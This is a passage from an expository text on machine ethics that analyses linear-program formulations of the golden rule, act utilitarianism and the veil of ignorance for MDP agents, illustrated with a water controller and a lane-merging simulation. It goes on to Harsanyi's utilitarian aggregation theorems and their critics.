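A linear program is an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the limits are sums of unknowns multiplied by known numbers. Standard software can solve large problems of this kind. An MDP becomes a linear program if the unknowns are the occupancy measures μ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

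maximise Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a), over all states and actions

subject to Σ μ(s′, a′) = d(s′) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · μ(s, a), for every state s′

and μ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The equation requires the agent's visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The water controller makes a single choice, so μ(A) + μ(B) + μ(C) = 1. The program maximises 3μ(A) + 4μ(B) + 5μ(C), so without a moral limit it sets μ(C) to 1.

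The golden rule adds a condition for every state, action and person:

[V̂ᵢ(s) − V̌ᵢ(s, a) > τ] · μ(s, a) = 0

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. If the action makes the person too much worse off, the condition becomes μ(s, a) = 0, so the agent may never take that action in state s. Otherwise it becomes 0 = 0 and has no effect. At a tolerance of 1, the conditions set μ(A) and μ(C) to 0, which leaves μ(B) = 1. At a tolerance of 0.5, the conditions set all three to 0, but they must add up to 1, so the program has no solution.

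Act utilitarianism is written the same way, with a bracket that equals 1 if the action's total is more than τ below the best total. Svegliato and colleagues had mentioned that a designer could express utilitarianism with nonlinear limits, which are generally harder to solve. The limit here is linear because the members' value functions are known in advance, so the program can compute every bracket before it searches for a policy.

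For the golden rule, the linear program is slightly more lenient than the original formula. The formula fails if any state lacks an acceptable action, even a state the agent never enters. The program has no solution only if the agent cannot avoid such states. The difference disappears if the agent might start in any state. If it always starts in the same state, the program seems more sensible, since an agent shouldn't fail a moral test because of a state that its policy avoids.

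The veil of ignorance restricts values, so Nashed and colleagues attach it to the other standard linear program for an MDP, whose unknowns are the state values V(s):

minimise Σ d(s) · V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], for every state and action

Each V(s) must be at least the value of every available action, and the minimisation then lowers it to the value of the best action. The veil adds the constraint |V(s) − Vᵢ(sᵢ)| ≤ τ for each pair of equivalent states.

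This combination can give different results from the formula. The fifth household has a policy worth 10, so the program requires V(s) to be at least 10. With the neighbour at 6 and a tolerance of 1, the veil requires V(s) to be at most 7. No number satisfies both, so the program has no solution, even though the modest policy passes the original test. The program can also accept a value that no policy achieves. If the neighbour's value were 13, the program could set V(s) to 12 and satisfy every condition, although no policy gives the household more than 10. A designer could instead compute the value each candidate policy achieves and check that against the veil, but the problem would then generally no longer be linear.

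### What the limits cost to compute

Nashed and colleagues give upper bounds on the work needed to generate each set of conditions. In the table, the agent has n states and a actions, each of the k members has m states, and the veil covers v factors. The last column is for n = m = 100, k = 4, a = 2 and v = 1.

| Principle | Number of conditions | Operations per condition, at most | Total in the example |
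|---|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | a · n · k | m + 3nm² + 4 | About 2.4 billion |
| Act utilitarianism | a · n | 3a · k · n · m² + 3 | About 4.8 billion |
| Veil of ignorance | n · k · m | v + 2 | 120,000 |

The nm² term adds the most computation. To forecast one person's future value, the agent goes through each state the person may be in, each state the agent may reach and each state the person may reach as a result. The veil requires no forecast, so it takes far less computation. The bound for act utilitarianism is higher than the one for the golden rule because it is based on a program that recalculates the total for every action each time it checks an action. A program that stored the totals would avoid most of the difference.

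These bounds describe the worst case, and the computation required falls sharply when most transitions have zero probability. Nashed and colleagues report that finding the best permitted policy often takes less time than generating the conditions.

The number of states is a more serious difficulty. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett explain in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) that the work of solving an MDP grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 states, and twenty give more than a million. Moral detail often requires extra factors, such as whether the hill resident has a newborn at home. Leaving out that factor makes the program faster, but the program then cannot distinguish a resident with a newborn from one without.

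Testing a whole plan can also be much harder than testing one action at a time. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel studied planning problems described by their variables, without a list of every state. Checking whether a given plan is permissible under their utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case. The check must show that no other plan could reach a better final state. The act utilitarian formula of Nashed and colleagues avoids this search because it compares only the next actions and takes as given how the members fare later.

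### How closely the formulas match the theories

Nashed and colleagues describe the golden rule in much the usual way, as treating others as you would want them to treat you. Their formula limits the losses that an action may impose on others, but has no term for how the agent would want to be treated. The agent may therefore always choose an action that leaves everyone where they are, even when it could easily help someone. For example, a person who would want to be rescued from a well could walk past someone else trapped in one and still comply.

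Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, compares three ways of making the rule precise:

- The agent checks an action against its own preferences, as if someone else were doing it to the agent. With n actions and p preferences this takes at most about n · p steps. The water controller has no use for water, so on this version it could leave everybody dry.
- The agent checks the action against the preferences of everyone affected. With o other people, this takes about n · p · o steps. For two actions, five preferences and eight billion people, that makes 80 billion, but the harder requirement is knowing what all those people prefer.
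- The agent applies the golden rule in its general behaviour in the way it would want others to apply it. This version can take account of intentions, respect and differences between people. Stenseke finds no useful way to measure its cost without a computational description of the agent that is to follow it.

The formula of Nashed and colleagues is closest to the version that uses other people's preferences, with a tolerance added. Stenseke criticizes that version for omitting the recursive part of the rule, in which agents consider how they would like others to take their preferences into account. The same criticism applies to the formula of Nashed and colleagues.

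Kant objected that under the golden rule a judge could not send a criminal to prison, because the judge would not want to go there. The problem remains when the formula uses the criminal's own preferences. Prison greatly lowers his value, so the formula forbids the sentence at any low tolerance. A tolerance high enough to permit it would also permit equally large losses for innocent people, because the formula does not account for desert or the reason for a loss.

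The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues is closer to this formula than most versions of the golden rule are. It forbids a plan if leaving out some of the plan's actions would have prevented a harm in the final state, so an agent that does nothing always complies. Their stricter alternative, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids an agent to let avoidable harm happen. It therefore requires the agent to help, but it can leave the agent without a permissible plan. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it towards one. The stricter principle forbids both choices, because doing nothing allows five avoidable deaths and pulling the lever causes one.

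Lindner and colleagues compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise, whereas the golden rule formula compares people's value before and after the action. This difference matters in the water example, where the present supply is ending whatever the controller does. If the residents' current value is what they have today, (8, 8, 8, 4), every option harms someone. If it is what they would have without a replacement, (0, 0, 0, 0), every option benefits everyone. The golden rule then forbids nothing, and the controller chooses C even at a tolerance of 0. A designer therefore has to justify the starting point before treating a loss measured from it as morally significant.

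The act utilitarian formula is closer to the theory it is named after, since it adds up welfare and favours the highest total. Unlike the theory, it allows a tolerance. At a tolerance of 4, the controller gives up 4 units of the residents' welfare to gain 1 unit of task reward, which a strict utilitarian would permit only if that unit were worth at least 4 units of welfare to someone. The formula also omits the interests of the agent's own user unless the designer lists that user as a member, while utilitarians count everybody.

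The veil of ignorance formula is the furthest of the three from the theory it is named after. A person behind Rawls's veil compares whole arrangements and chooses one without knowing which position in it will be hers. The formula compares the agent with other people under a single policy and rules out large gaps between them. With a tolerance of 5, a policy that gives the agent 100 and everyone else 90 fails, while one that gives everyone 3 passes. Someone who could turn out to be any of these people would prefer the first policy, because even its worst position is thirty times better. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose behind the veil, but neither argued for near-equality regardless of how badly off it left everyone.

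### Values fixed in advance

All three formulas take each member's value function as given. In their driving example, Nashed and colleagues give the other drivers the value function of a driver pursuing its own task without any moral limit. The agent plans its own task over many steps, but its moral forecast covers one step and uses these value functions to estimate everything after that.

The estimate may be wrong because it does not depend on what the agent will actually do. Suppose the controller could cut off the hill for a day to fit a larger pipe. Suppose also that the hill resident's value function assigns 1 to being cut off, because it is calculated as if nobody will reconnect her. The work then appears to lower her value by 3, and the golden rule forbids it at any tolerance below 3. Lindner and colleagues warn that a planner that evaluates each action in isolation may reject a temporary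 loss that leads to a much better result.

A more optimistic estimate causes a different problem. Suppose the pipe has broken and her value function gives this state a 6 because it assumes that the controller will repair the pipe tomorrow. If the controller waits a day, she is still in the same state and its value is still 6, so the delay does not count as a loss. The controller can therefore pass the test every day without ever repairing the pipe.

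Small losses can similarly accumulate. At a tolerance of 1, the controller may lower the hill resident's value from 4 to 3, then to 2, and then to 1, because each decision starts from her current value. The formula limits the loss at each step but not the total over a series of steps. Nashed and colleagues' claim that the golden rule, unlike act utilitarianism, bounds the agent's effects on others is therefore true only of individual steps.

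*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats such shortcuts as part of moral reasoning, which it describes as a calculation that a finite agent can only approximate, by grouping people together and looking a limited number of steps ahead. It judges an approximation by how much worse its decisions are than those of an ideal agent with unlimited resources. By this standard, a one-step forecast is acceptable if a longer one would rarely change the decision. That condition plausibly holds when a car lets another car merge, but it is less likely to hold when a controller manages a reservoir through a dry summer.

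Nashed and colleagues describe their principles as simplified frameworks that approximate well-known ethical theories in a tractable way. They acknowledge that the principles miss some of the theories' nuances and encourage others to develop more complex versions. They also point out that philosophers have found serious counterexamples to every major ethical theory, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect formula. In their 2023 review of the field, they knew of no system of this kind in real-world use.

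Their reply is strongest for act utilitarianism, where better forecasts and a smaller tolerance would bring the formula closer to the theory. It is weaker for the other two because, however good the forecasts, the golden rule formula would not require help and a limit on inequality would not be a choice made in ignorance. A developer who uses these two formulas would do better to describe and defend them as a cap on individual losses and a cap on the gap between the agent and others.

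## The three limits compared in a lane-merging problem

Nashed and colleagues applied act utilitarianism, the golden rule and the veil of ignorance to one simulated problem, in which two lanes of traffic merge into one. A car with the right of way can keep going or let in a car from the other lane. Usually only a few moments of waiting are at stake, but one car may get home sooner by delaying other drivers, so the three principles can lead to different choices.

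### The simulated road

Five variables make up each car's state:

- whether the car is moving;
- its lane, which either has the right of way or has to merge;
- its position in that lane, from 1 (next to merge) to N (last);
- the number of cars still to merge from the left lane, from 0 to N;
- the same number for the right lane.

With two cars per lane, these variables have 2 · 2 · 2 · 3 · 3 = 72 combinations. The model also has a goal state, which a car enters after merging and never leaves.

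A car with the right of way can either "allow", which makes room for a car from the other lane, or "continue", which merges the car itself and keeps the other one out. Each time step a car spends before the single-lane stretch gives it a reward of −1, so its value is roughly minus its expected waiting time. The transition probabilities favour one lane over the other, and moving lanes over stationary ones, so two drivers in otherwise identical positions can expect different waits.

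The moral community consists of all other cars within a certain distance. They share the agent's states, goal and unconstrained value function. The correspondence function contains simple facts about the road, such as that no other car can be at the front of the left lane if the agent is there. The impact function contains similar facts, such as that each car behind the agent moves up one place if the agent merges.

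Without a moral limit, the car always continues. Nashed and colleagues warn that "allow" is still not always the ethical choice, because whether an action is ethical depends on the state and the principle.

### What the car did at each tolerance

The comparison used two cars per lane, four in all.

| Principle | No policy passes | Always allows | Allows in some states | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
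| Act utilitarianism | – | Below 1.80 | 1.80 to just under 3.80 | 3.80 or more |
| Golden rule | – | – | Below 0.48 | 0.48 or more |
| Golden rule, added accident risk | Below 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 or more |
| Veil over the lane | Below 1.69 | – | – | 1.69 or more |
| Veil over whether the car is moving | Below 1.50 | – | – | 1.50 or more |
| Veil over both | Below 1.78 | – | – | 1.78 or more |

Act utilitarianism favours letting cars in partly because the total excludes the agent's own delay. Suppose all four cars are waiting and the agent is at the front of its lane. If it lets a car in, the first car in the other lane merges and the second moves up. If it continues, only the car behind it moves up. Continuing makes the total lower than the best available, by an amount that varies between states. The agent continues once the tolerance covers the shortfall in that state. The thresholds therefore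 imply that the shortfall ranges from 1.80 to 3.80 across the states examined, where 1 is about one time step of waiting for one driver.

The golden rule compares each driver's prospects before and after the action. Suppose a waiting driver has a value of −4, which would rise to 0 if the agent let her in. If the agent continues and her value stays at −4, act utilitarianism counts 4 units of forgone benefit, while the golden rule counts no loss because her prospects have not worsened.

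The published thresholds show that this difference matters. In the state with a shortfall of 3.80, at most four drivers share it, so at least one is 0.95 or more worse off than if the agent had allowed. Always continuing leaves nobody more than 0.48 below her present value, so at least 0.47 of that driver's disadvantage is help she did not receive. The golden rule formula ignores this part.

In the version with added accident risk, there is at least one state where every action gives somebody an expected loss of 0.50 or more, so no policy satisfies the golden rule at a tolerance below 0.50. At 0.50, the policy of always continuing does, but the car would have followed that policy without any moral principle. A designer who raised the tolerance until the program returned a policy would end up with a principle that had no effect.

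The veil of ignorance has the same all-or-nothing pattern for a different reason. Its linear program rules out values below the best the car can achieve, so the tolerance has to cover the whole gap between drivers. The thresholds therefore measure the gap between lanes (1.69) or between moving and stationary cars (1.50). A veil over both variables makes more pairs of situations count as equivalent, so its threshold of 1.78 had to be at least as high as the other two. All these results are for policies that choose one action per state. Nashed and colleagues note that randomized policies could still mix the two actions.

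They think the veil of ignorance is often too restrictive. A designer could select the states in which equality matters, but they concede that the connection with the veil would then be tenuous. The formula also requires every member's state variables to be among the agent's own. This works for identical cars but is awkward for a pedestrian, whose situation includes things the car's variables don't describe.

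### Flat prices and unreachable policies

As the tolerance rises, the price of morality eventually falls to zero, but it does not fall with every policy change, because it is the largest loss of task value in any state. Suppose the principle reduces the car's task value by 3 in one state and by 1 in another. A higher tolerance might let the car continue in the second state, which removes the loss of 1 and improves its average performance but leaves the price at 3. Under act utilitarianism, Nashed and colleagues found policy changes that left the price unchanged. This could not happen in the water example, because its controller faces a single choice and every change of policy changes the price.

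Some policies cannot be produced at any tolerance. The golden rule never made the car always allow, and the only policy it shared with act utilitarianism was always continuing. This is because the same tolerance applies to every state. Suppose continuing harms others by 1 in situation X and by 2 in situation Y. As the tolerance rises, the car first allows in both, then continues in X only, then continues in both. It never allows in X while continuing in Y. Ten such states have 1,024 possible combinations of the two actions, but a single principle can produce at most eleven of them if continuing is always better for the task.

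A defender of the principles could reply that the missing policies should be excluded because they accept a larger harm and refuse a smaller one. That reply holds only if the principle measures everything that matters. For example, a designer might want the car to allow the merge in state X because the waiting driver has already watched several cars go past, but none of the five variables records how many have passed. Setting a separate tolerance for each state would make more policies available, but the designer would then be close to writing the policy by hand.

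Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that predicting which policy a principle will produce remains hard, although they think it is easier than predicting the effect of changing the reward. They recommend work on making such systems easier to interpret.

### When the agent guesses about other drivers

An ablation is an experiment that disables part of a system to find out what that part contributed. Nashed and colleagues replaced the correspondence functions with uniform guesses, so the agent treated every state of another car as equally likely. They did the same to the impact functions, so the agent treated every change in another car's state as equally likely, whatever action it took. They left the value functions intact, so the agent still had the correct value for how well a driver fares in each state.

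| What the agent guesses | Act utilitarianism | Golden rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where the other cars are | Allows in some states below 23.43, then always continues | No policy below 60.00, then always continues |
| How its actions affect them | Always continues | Always continues |
| Both | Always continues | Always continues |

An agent without a real impact function forecasts the same future for everyone else under both actions. The utilitarian totals are therefore equal, so both actions pass even at a tolerance of 0, and the car continues because that is better for its task. The golden rule calculation also shows no loss to anyone in any state.

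This failure is dangerous because a designer could mistake it for success. The program has a solution, the policy passes its test, and the price of morality is zero. The designer might conclude that the car can behave well on this road with no loss of performance, when in fact the principle has not changed the car's behaviour.

Guessing the other cars' positions distorts the tolerance scale instead. The tolerance at which the car always continues rises about sixfold under act utilitarianism and 125-fold under the golden rule. A tolerance that a designer chose assuming good models would no longer have the same effect.

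Designers of a real car are less likely to use uniform guesses than a model that is right about most drivers but wrong about lorries, or one that underestimates how long a blocked lane stays blocked. The ablation shows that both principles depend on both functions, but not how accurate the functions need to be. Nashed and colleagues leave that question to future research on standards.

### How far the results carry

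The tolerance ranges are solutions to a fully specified problem, so sampling error is not a concern. However, other problems might not give similar results. Nashed and colleagues say that two cars per lane capture all the decision-making nuance of a longer queue, but they give tolerance ranges only for that case.

The drivers are also identical. Nobody is on the way to hospital, and everyone's waiting time is measured on the same scale. So the golden rule's separate models have no differences between people to represent, and the difficulty of comparing one person's welfare with another's does not arise.

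The tolerances in different rows of the table also can't be compared directly, because they measure different quantities. The golden rule's 0.48 is one driver's loss from her present position, act utilitarianism's 3.80 is a combined shortfall from the best total, and the veil's 1.69 is a gap between the agent and someone else. The roughly eightfold difference between the first two therefore doesn't show that one principle is eight times as lenient as the other. The table is better evidence of which kinds of policy each principle can produce, which is also what Nashed and colleagues conclude from it.

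The timing tests went up to seven cars per lane, or 14 agents with over 1,700 states each. At that size, the worst-case formula for the golden rule gives roughly 800 trillion operations. The measured times for the golden rule and act utilitarianism coincided and were far below the theoretical ones, because most transitions on this road are impossible. A busy junction, where each car can go several ways, would have fewer impossible transitions, so the gap between measured and theoretical times might be smaller there. The veil took much less time than either the golden rule or act utilitarianism.

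Later driving research has used more detailed simulations but has not repeated this comparison. In *Z-Merge* (2025), cars joining a motorway can change lanes, accelerate, brake and adjust the gaps between them, but the aims are efficiency, safety and comfort. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, pay particular attention to pedestrians and cyclists, whom the merging problem omits. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) compares a utilitarian rule with a Kantian rule of staying on course.

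Richer simulations would still miss some flaws. In their 2023 review, Nashed and colleagues argue that a decision model's flaws are nearly impossible to find until the agent acts in the real world, where testing is expensive and often unsafe. Testing a policy under several sets of transition probabilities is a partial substitute. The accident version of the merging problem is a small example of this check. The golden rule had always permitted some policy, but in the accident version it permitted none below 0.50. The published table has no accident version for act utilitarianism, which would have had to permit at least one policy even there.

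### When no policy passes

Nashed and colleagues count the golden rule's failure in the accident version as a benefit, because the program stops before it produces an unsafe policy. Such a warning is useful, but their ablation weakens the argument. Of the six combinations of principle and missing information, only the golden rule with guessed positions led to a failure that a designer would notice. Whenever the impact functions were missing, the car passed at every tolerance. The absence of a failure is therefore reassuring only if the models are good.

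If conditions change while the car is in the queue and no policy passes, the car must still do something. Braking and waiting are choices too, and they affect the drivers behind.

Minimum-violation planning is one way to handle such cases. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues consider a car that can reach its goal only by breaking some safety rules, such as the rule to always travel in the right lane. Their algorithm finds a path to the goal with the lowest possible level of unsafety.

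A designer could adapt this idea to the golden rule. In a state where every action exceeds the tolerance, the car would take the action whose largest loss to any one person is smallest. It would keep the original tolerance everywhere else, which would avoid raising the tolerance to 0.50 in every state, the change that left the golden rule with no effect in the accident version. Engineers could still treat each state where every action exceeds the tolerance as a warning before releasing the car.

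The adaptation would need to reverse the original's priorities. Reyes Castro and colleagues guarantee that the car reaches its goal and minimise rule violations subject to that guarantee, so the car breaks a safety rule whenever the rule blocks the task. An ethically compliant system puts compliance before the task. If a car could avoid endangering anyone by waiting for a long gap in the traffic, a guarantee of arrival might make it merge without waiting, to spare its passengers a delay.

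## Adding up everyone's welfare

The utilitarian sum ranks options by the total welfare of everyone affected:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here wᵢ is the welfare of person i. In the water example, the controller chooses A, which has a total welfare of 31, against 27 for B and 24 for C. It also chose A under the act utilitarian limit at a tolerance of 0.

Adding up welfare requires gains and losses to be comparable between people, but the total does not depend on who gains. If the hill resident's welfare under A fell from 1 to 0, leaving her with no usable water, A would still have the highest total, 30.

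Welfare numbers can be combined in ways other than adding, so the choice to add needs a justification. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone concerned, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify the summing. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare also took it for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding in the 1950s, and both start from how people choose between gambles.

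### Utility measured by gambles

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, derives numbers from a ranking of prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The ranking must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
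- Independence: if P is better than Q, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both leaves the P mixture better.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some gamble between P and R is better than Q, and another is worse.

The hill resident likes C best and A least. If her utility is set at 1 for C and 0 for A, her utility for B is the probability p at which B for certain is exactly as good for her as a gamble that gives C with probability p and otherwise A. This might be 0.4 for her and 0.6 for a more cautious person. Given the axioms, a prospect is better for her exactly when its expected utility is higher. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, so one can multiply all her utilities by a positive number or add a constant without changing the ranking.

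"Utility" below means a number of this kind, as distinct from welfare. Most of the dispute over Harsanyi's work is about whether the two are the same.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, identified moral judgements with the preferences of someone who does not know which position in society will be hers and has the same chance of each. William Vickrey had sketched a similar argument in 1945. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reconstruct it, the argument has three premises:

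- One prospect is at least as good as another exactly when an observer with an equal chance of taking anyone's place would find it at least as preferable.
- The observer is rational, so her preferences satisfy the four axioms.
- The observer is sympathetic. On the assumption that she will be a particular person, she ranks prospects by how good they are for that person.

She therefore ranks options by the average of the residents' utilities, all measured on her own scale. If those utilities equal the welfare numbers, A has the highest average, at 7.75. She chooses it, accepting a one-in-four chance of a life at 1 in exchange for a three-in-four chance of a life at 10. Rawls thought that a person behind his veil of ignorance should ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst position is best. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), Harsanyi replied that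 the veil is useful only with a satisfactory decision rule, and that Rawls had not chosen one.

Vickrey's observer doesn't know her income but keeps her own tastes. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) also required the observer to judge each position by the attitudes and tastes of the person who holds it. An observer who dislikes gardening would therefore have to value water for the hill resident's vegetables as the hill resident does.

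This makes the observer more impartial, but it also makes her task harder. She must compare being the hill resident, with the hill resident's tastes, to being a valley resident with quite different tastes. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that two observers could make this comparison differently and reach different sums. Harsanyi needs all observers to agree, and Mongin finds no adequate defence of that assumption.

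Mongin also separates two steps that Harsanyi combines: from impartiality to ignorance of one's position, and from ignorance to equal probabilities. The second step relies on an old and much disputed rule that possibilities one knows nothing about are equally likely. An observer who thought she was more likely to end up in the valley would give the valley more weight. One could defend equal chances directly, as a way of treating people equally, but then the argument assumes part of the impartiality it was supposed to explain. Mongin concludes that the theorem cannot fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality.

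The argument also assumes that the observer is indifferent between chance about who she will be and chance about what will happen to that person. Grant, Kajii and colleagues show that requiring this indifference leads to Harsanyi's utilitarianism, but also forces her to ignore fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk. She might reasonably care about the distinction, because a coin toss that decides which resident she will be, when the hill is certain to go short, is not obviously equivalent to one that decides which resident goes short.

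### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 argument concerns a fixed group of people and does not use the observer. It has three premises, stated here in terms of what is good for people, although Harsanyi wrote of preferences.

1. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person satisfies the expected utility axioms.
2. The overall moral ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms.
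3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the ex ante Pareto condition, "ex ante" because it compares prospects before anyone knows the outcome.)

The conclusion is that the overall ranking follows the expected value of a weighted sum of utilities:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, with every weight aᵢ above 0

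Harsanyi's original third premise covered only cases in which everyone is indifferent. He noted that a further postulate was needed to guarantee that nobody's utility counts negatively.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs little mathematics. Here the two people are one valley resident and the hill resident, and each person's utility runs from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best). U(v, h) is the overall value of an outcome that gives them utilities v and h, with U(0, 0) = 0. The proof assumes that any outcome for one person can occur with any outcome for the other.

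**Step 1.** Compare two plans that depend on a fair coin. Under the first, heads gives (v, h) and tails gives (0, 0), so the two people do well or badly together. Under the second, heads gives (v, 0) and tails gives (0, h), so they take turns. The valley resident has an even chance of v or 0 under both plans, and the hill resident has an even chance of h or 0. The plans are equally good for each of them, so by premise 3 they are equally good overall. By premise 2, their expected overall values must then be equal:

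½ U(v, h) + ½ U(0, 0) = ½ U(v, 0) + ½ U(0, h)

Since U(0, 0) is 0, this gives U(v, h) = U(v, 0) + U(0, h).

**Step 2.** By the definition of utility, an outcome with utility v is as good for the valley resident as a gamble with probability v of her best outcome and probability 1 − v of her worst. If the hill resident gets 0 either way, the two are equally good overall by premise 3. So U(v, 0) = v · U(1, 0). The same reasoning gives U(0, h) = h · U(0, 1).

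**Step 3.** Let a = U(1, 0) and b = U(0, 1). Then U(v, h) = a·v + b·h. Both weights are positive because, by premise 3, (1, 0) and (0, 1) rank above (0, 0).

An egalitarian will probably reject step 1. Under the first plan both people can get the best outcome, whereas under the second, one person is certain to get the worst while the other may do well. The theorem implies that these plans are equally good. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that applying the axioms to society also gives no value to a fair lottery.

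### Equal weights

The three premises do not require the controller to choose A. With welfare in place of utility, they also allow a weight of 3 for the hill resident and 1 for each valley resident, and these weights favour C, as equal group weights did.

One also cannot read the weights as measures of importance. Doubling all the hill resident's utilities and halving her weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, and with suitable scales every weight can be 1. As Greaves notes, an unweighted sum of separately measured utilities is therefore still only weighted utilitarianism, since the choice of scales may already give some people more weight than others.

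Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. So (10, 10, 10, 1) must be as good as (1, 10, 10, 10), where the last number in each list is the hill resident's welfare. If her weight is 3 and everyone else's is 1, the first outcome scores 33 and the second 51, so impartiality rules out that weight.

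The general argument takes two people whose utility functions, u₁ and u₂, already have the weights built in. For any welfare levels x and y, swapping the two people's positions must make no difference:

u₁(x) + u₂(y) = u₁(y) + u₂(x)

Rearranging gives u₂(y) − u₁(y) = u₂(x) − u₁(x), so the two functions differ by the same amount at every welfare level. This constant cancels out when one compares options. The controller therefore applies a single function u to each person's welfare and adds up the results.

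This principle makes sense only if people's welfare levels can be compared. Harsanyi thought that even someone who doubts such comparisons ends up acting as if she made them, much as a rational gambler acts as if she assigned probabilities. That may be so, but her weights then reflect her own moral judgement, and another person can satisfy the three original premises with different weights.

### Is utility the same as welfare?

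Even with impartiality, the controller has a reason to maximise the sum of u(w), not yet the sum of w. Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s and John Weymark developed it later. The water example shows how much can depend on the function u:

| Option | u(w) = w | u(w) = √w | u(w) = ln w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 10.49 | 6.91 |
| B | 27 | 10.22 | 7.34 |
| C | 24 | 9.80 | 7.17 |

Each column is consistent with all of Harsanyi's premises and with impartiality. The first two favour A, but the logarithm favours B. A person whose utility is the logarithm of her welfare is cautious. For her, a sure 3 is as good as an even chance of 1 or 9, which averages 5. If all four residents are like this, the theorem implies that the controller should give up 4 units of total welfare to improve welfare on the hill.

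Harsanyi did establish a link between risk and inequality. If it is good for people to be neutral about risks to their welfare, the controller should simply add welfare up. If it is good for them to be cautious about those risks, the controller should give extra weight to gains for the worse off, a view called prioritarianism. On these premises, a designer who is cautious on each resident's behalf must also care about inequality between residents.

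Sen accepted that, given the premises, social welfare is linear in von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. But he objected that people need not mean those utilities when they talk about welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to act like a utilitarian while using words that hid the fact. Greaves acknowledges that this reply doesn't answer the objection, but she thinks Harsanyi was right to be unmoved by it.

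Her reason is that the word "well-being" may have had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. She imagines people moving cubic packages through doorways. They can tell which package is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, people might know that B is better than A for the hill resident even if there is no fact about how much better. Harsanyi could then adopt the utility scale to make "how much better" precise, and utilitarianism would be true on that scale.

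The reply depends on there being no independent scale that better deserves to be called a measure of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several candidates. One is based on how many years in a given condition are as good as one year in a better condition. Another, which goes back to Francis Edgeworth, is based on the number of smallest noticeable steps in pleasure. A third is based on how people rank changes, for example whether they think going from A to B is a bigger improvement than going from B to C. Each requires its own assumptions. The first, for instance, requires that there be no diminishing returns to a longer life. But if any of these scales measures something real, Sen's question is meaningful after all.

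In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends a scale based on just perceivable increments of happiness. In an earlier paper, Ng (1999) argued that this subjective utility is the same as von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, apart from the zero point. This would support Harsanyi's position in a different way from Greaves's defence, because welfare would have its own scale and people's preferences between gambles would reveal it.

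One can also close the gap by adding Bernoulli's hypothesis, the premise that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when it gives them at least as much expected welfare. But this implies that taking a fair double-or-nothing bet on all of one's welfare is just as good as declining it, which few people would believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk support the hypothesis indirectly, arguing that impartiality already forces everyone to have the same attitude to risk and that risk neutrality seems privileged among the possible attitudes because it is symmetrical. Symmetry seems a weak reason, since the shared attitude could just as well be a cautious one.

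A designer's case for adding welfare numbers depends largely on where the numbers came from. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding them if they come from choices between gambles and the designer has put them on a common scale. If they come from tank levels or a satisfaction survey, the designer needs a separate reason to add the numbers themselves rather than, say, their logarithms.

### People who disagree about the probabilities

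The proof relied on a coin that both people considered fair, but in real decisions people seldom agree on the probabilities. Suppose the controller could drill a well that will feed either the valley or the hill, depending on the rock. Whoever gets the water will have 10 and the other person 0. The valley resident is 80% sure that the water will flow to the valley, and the hill resident is 80% sure that it will flow to the hill. Each expects 8, so both prefer drilling to a safe scheme that gives each 6.

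The Pareto condition, applied to people's own beliefs, requires the controller to drill. But drilling gives a total of 10 wherever the water goes, and the safe scheme gives 12, so the equally weighted sum favors the safe scheme whatever probabilities the controller assigns. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* that Harsanyi's results for agreed probabilities do not generally extend to cases like this.

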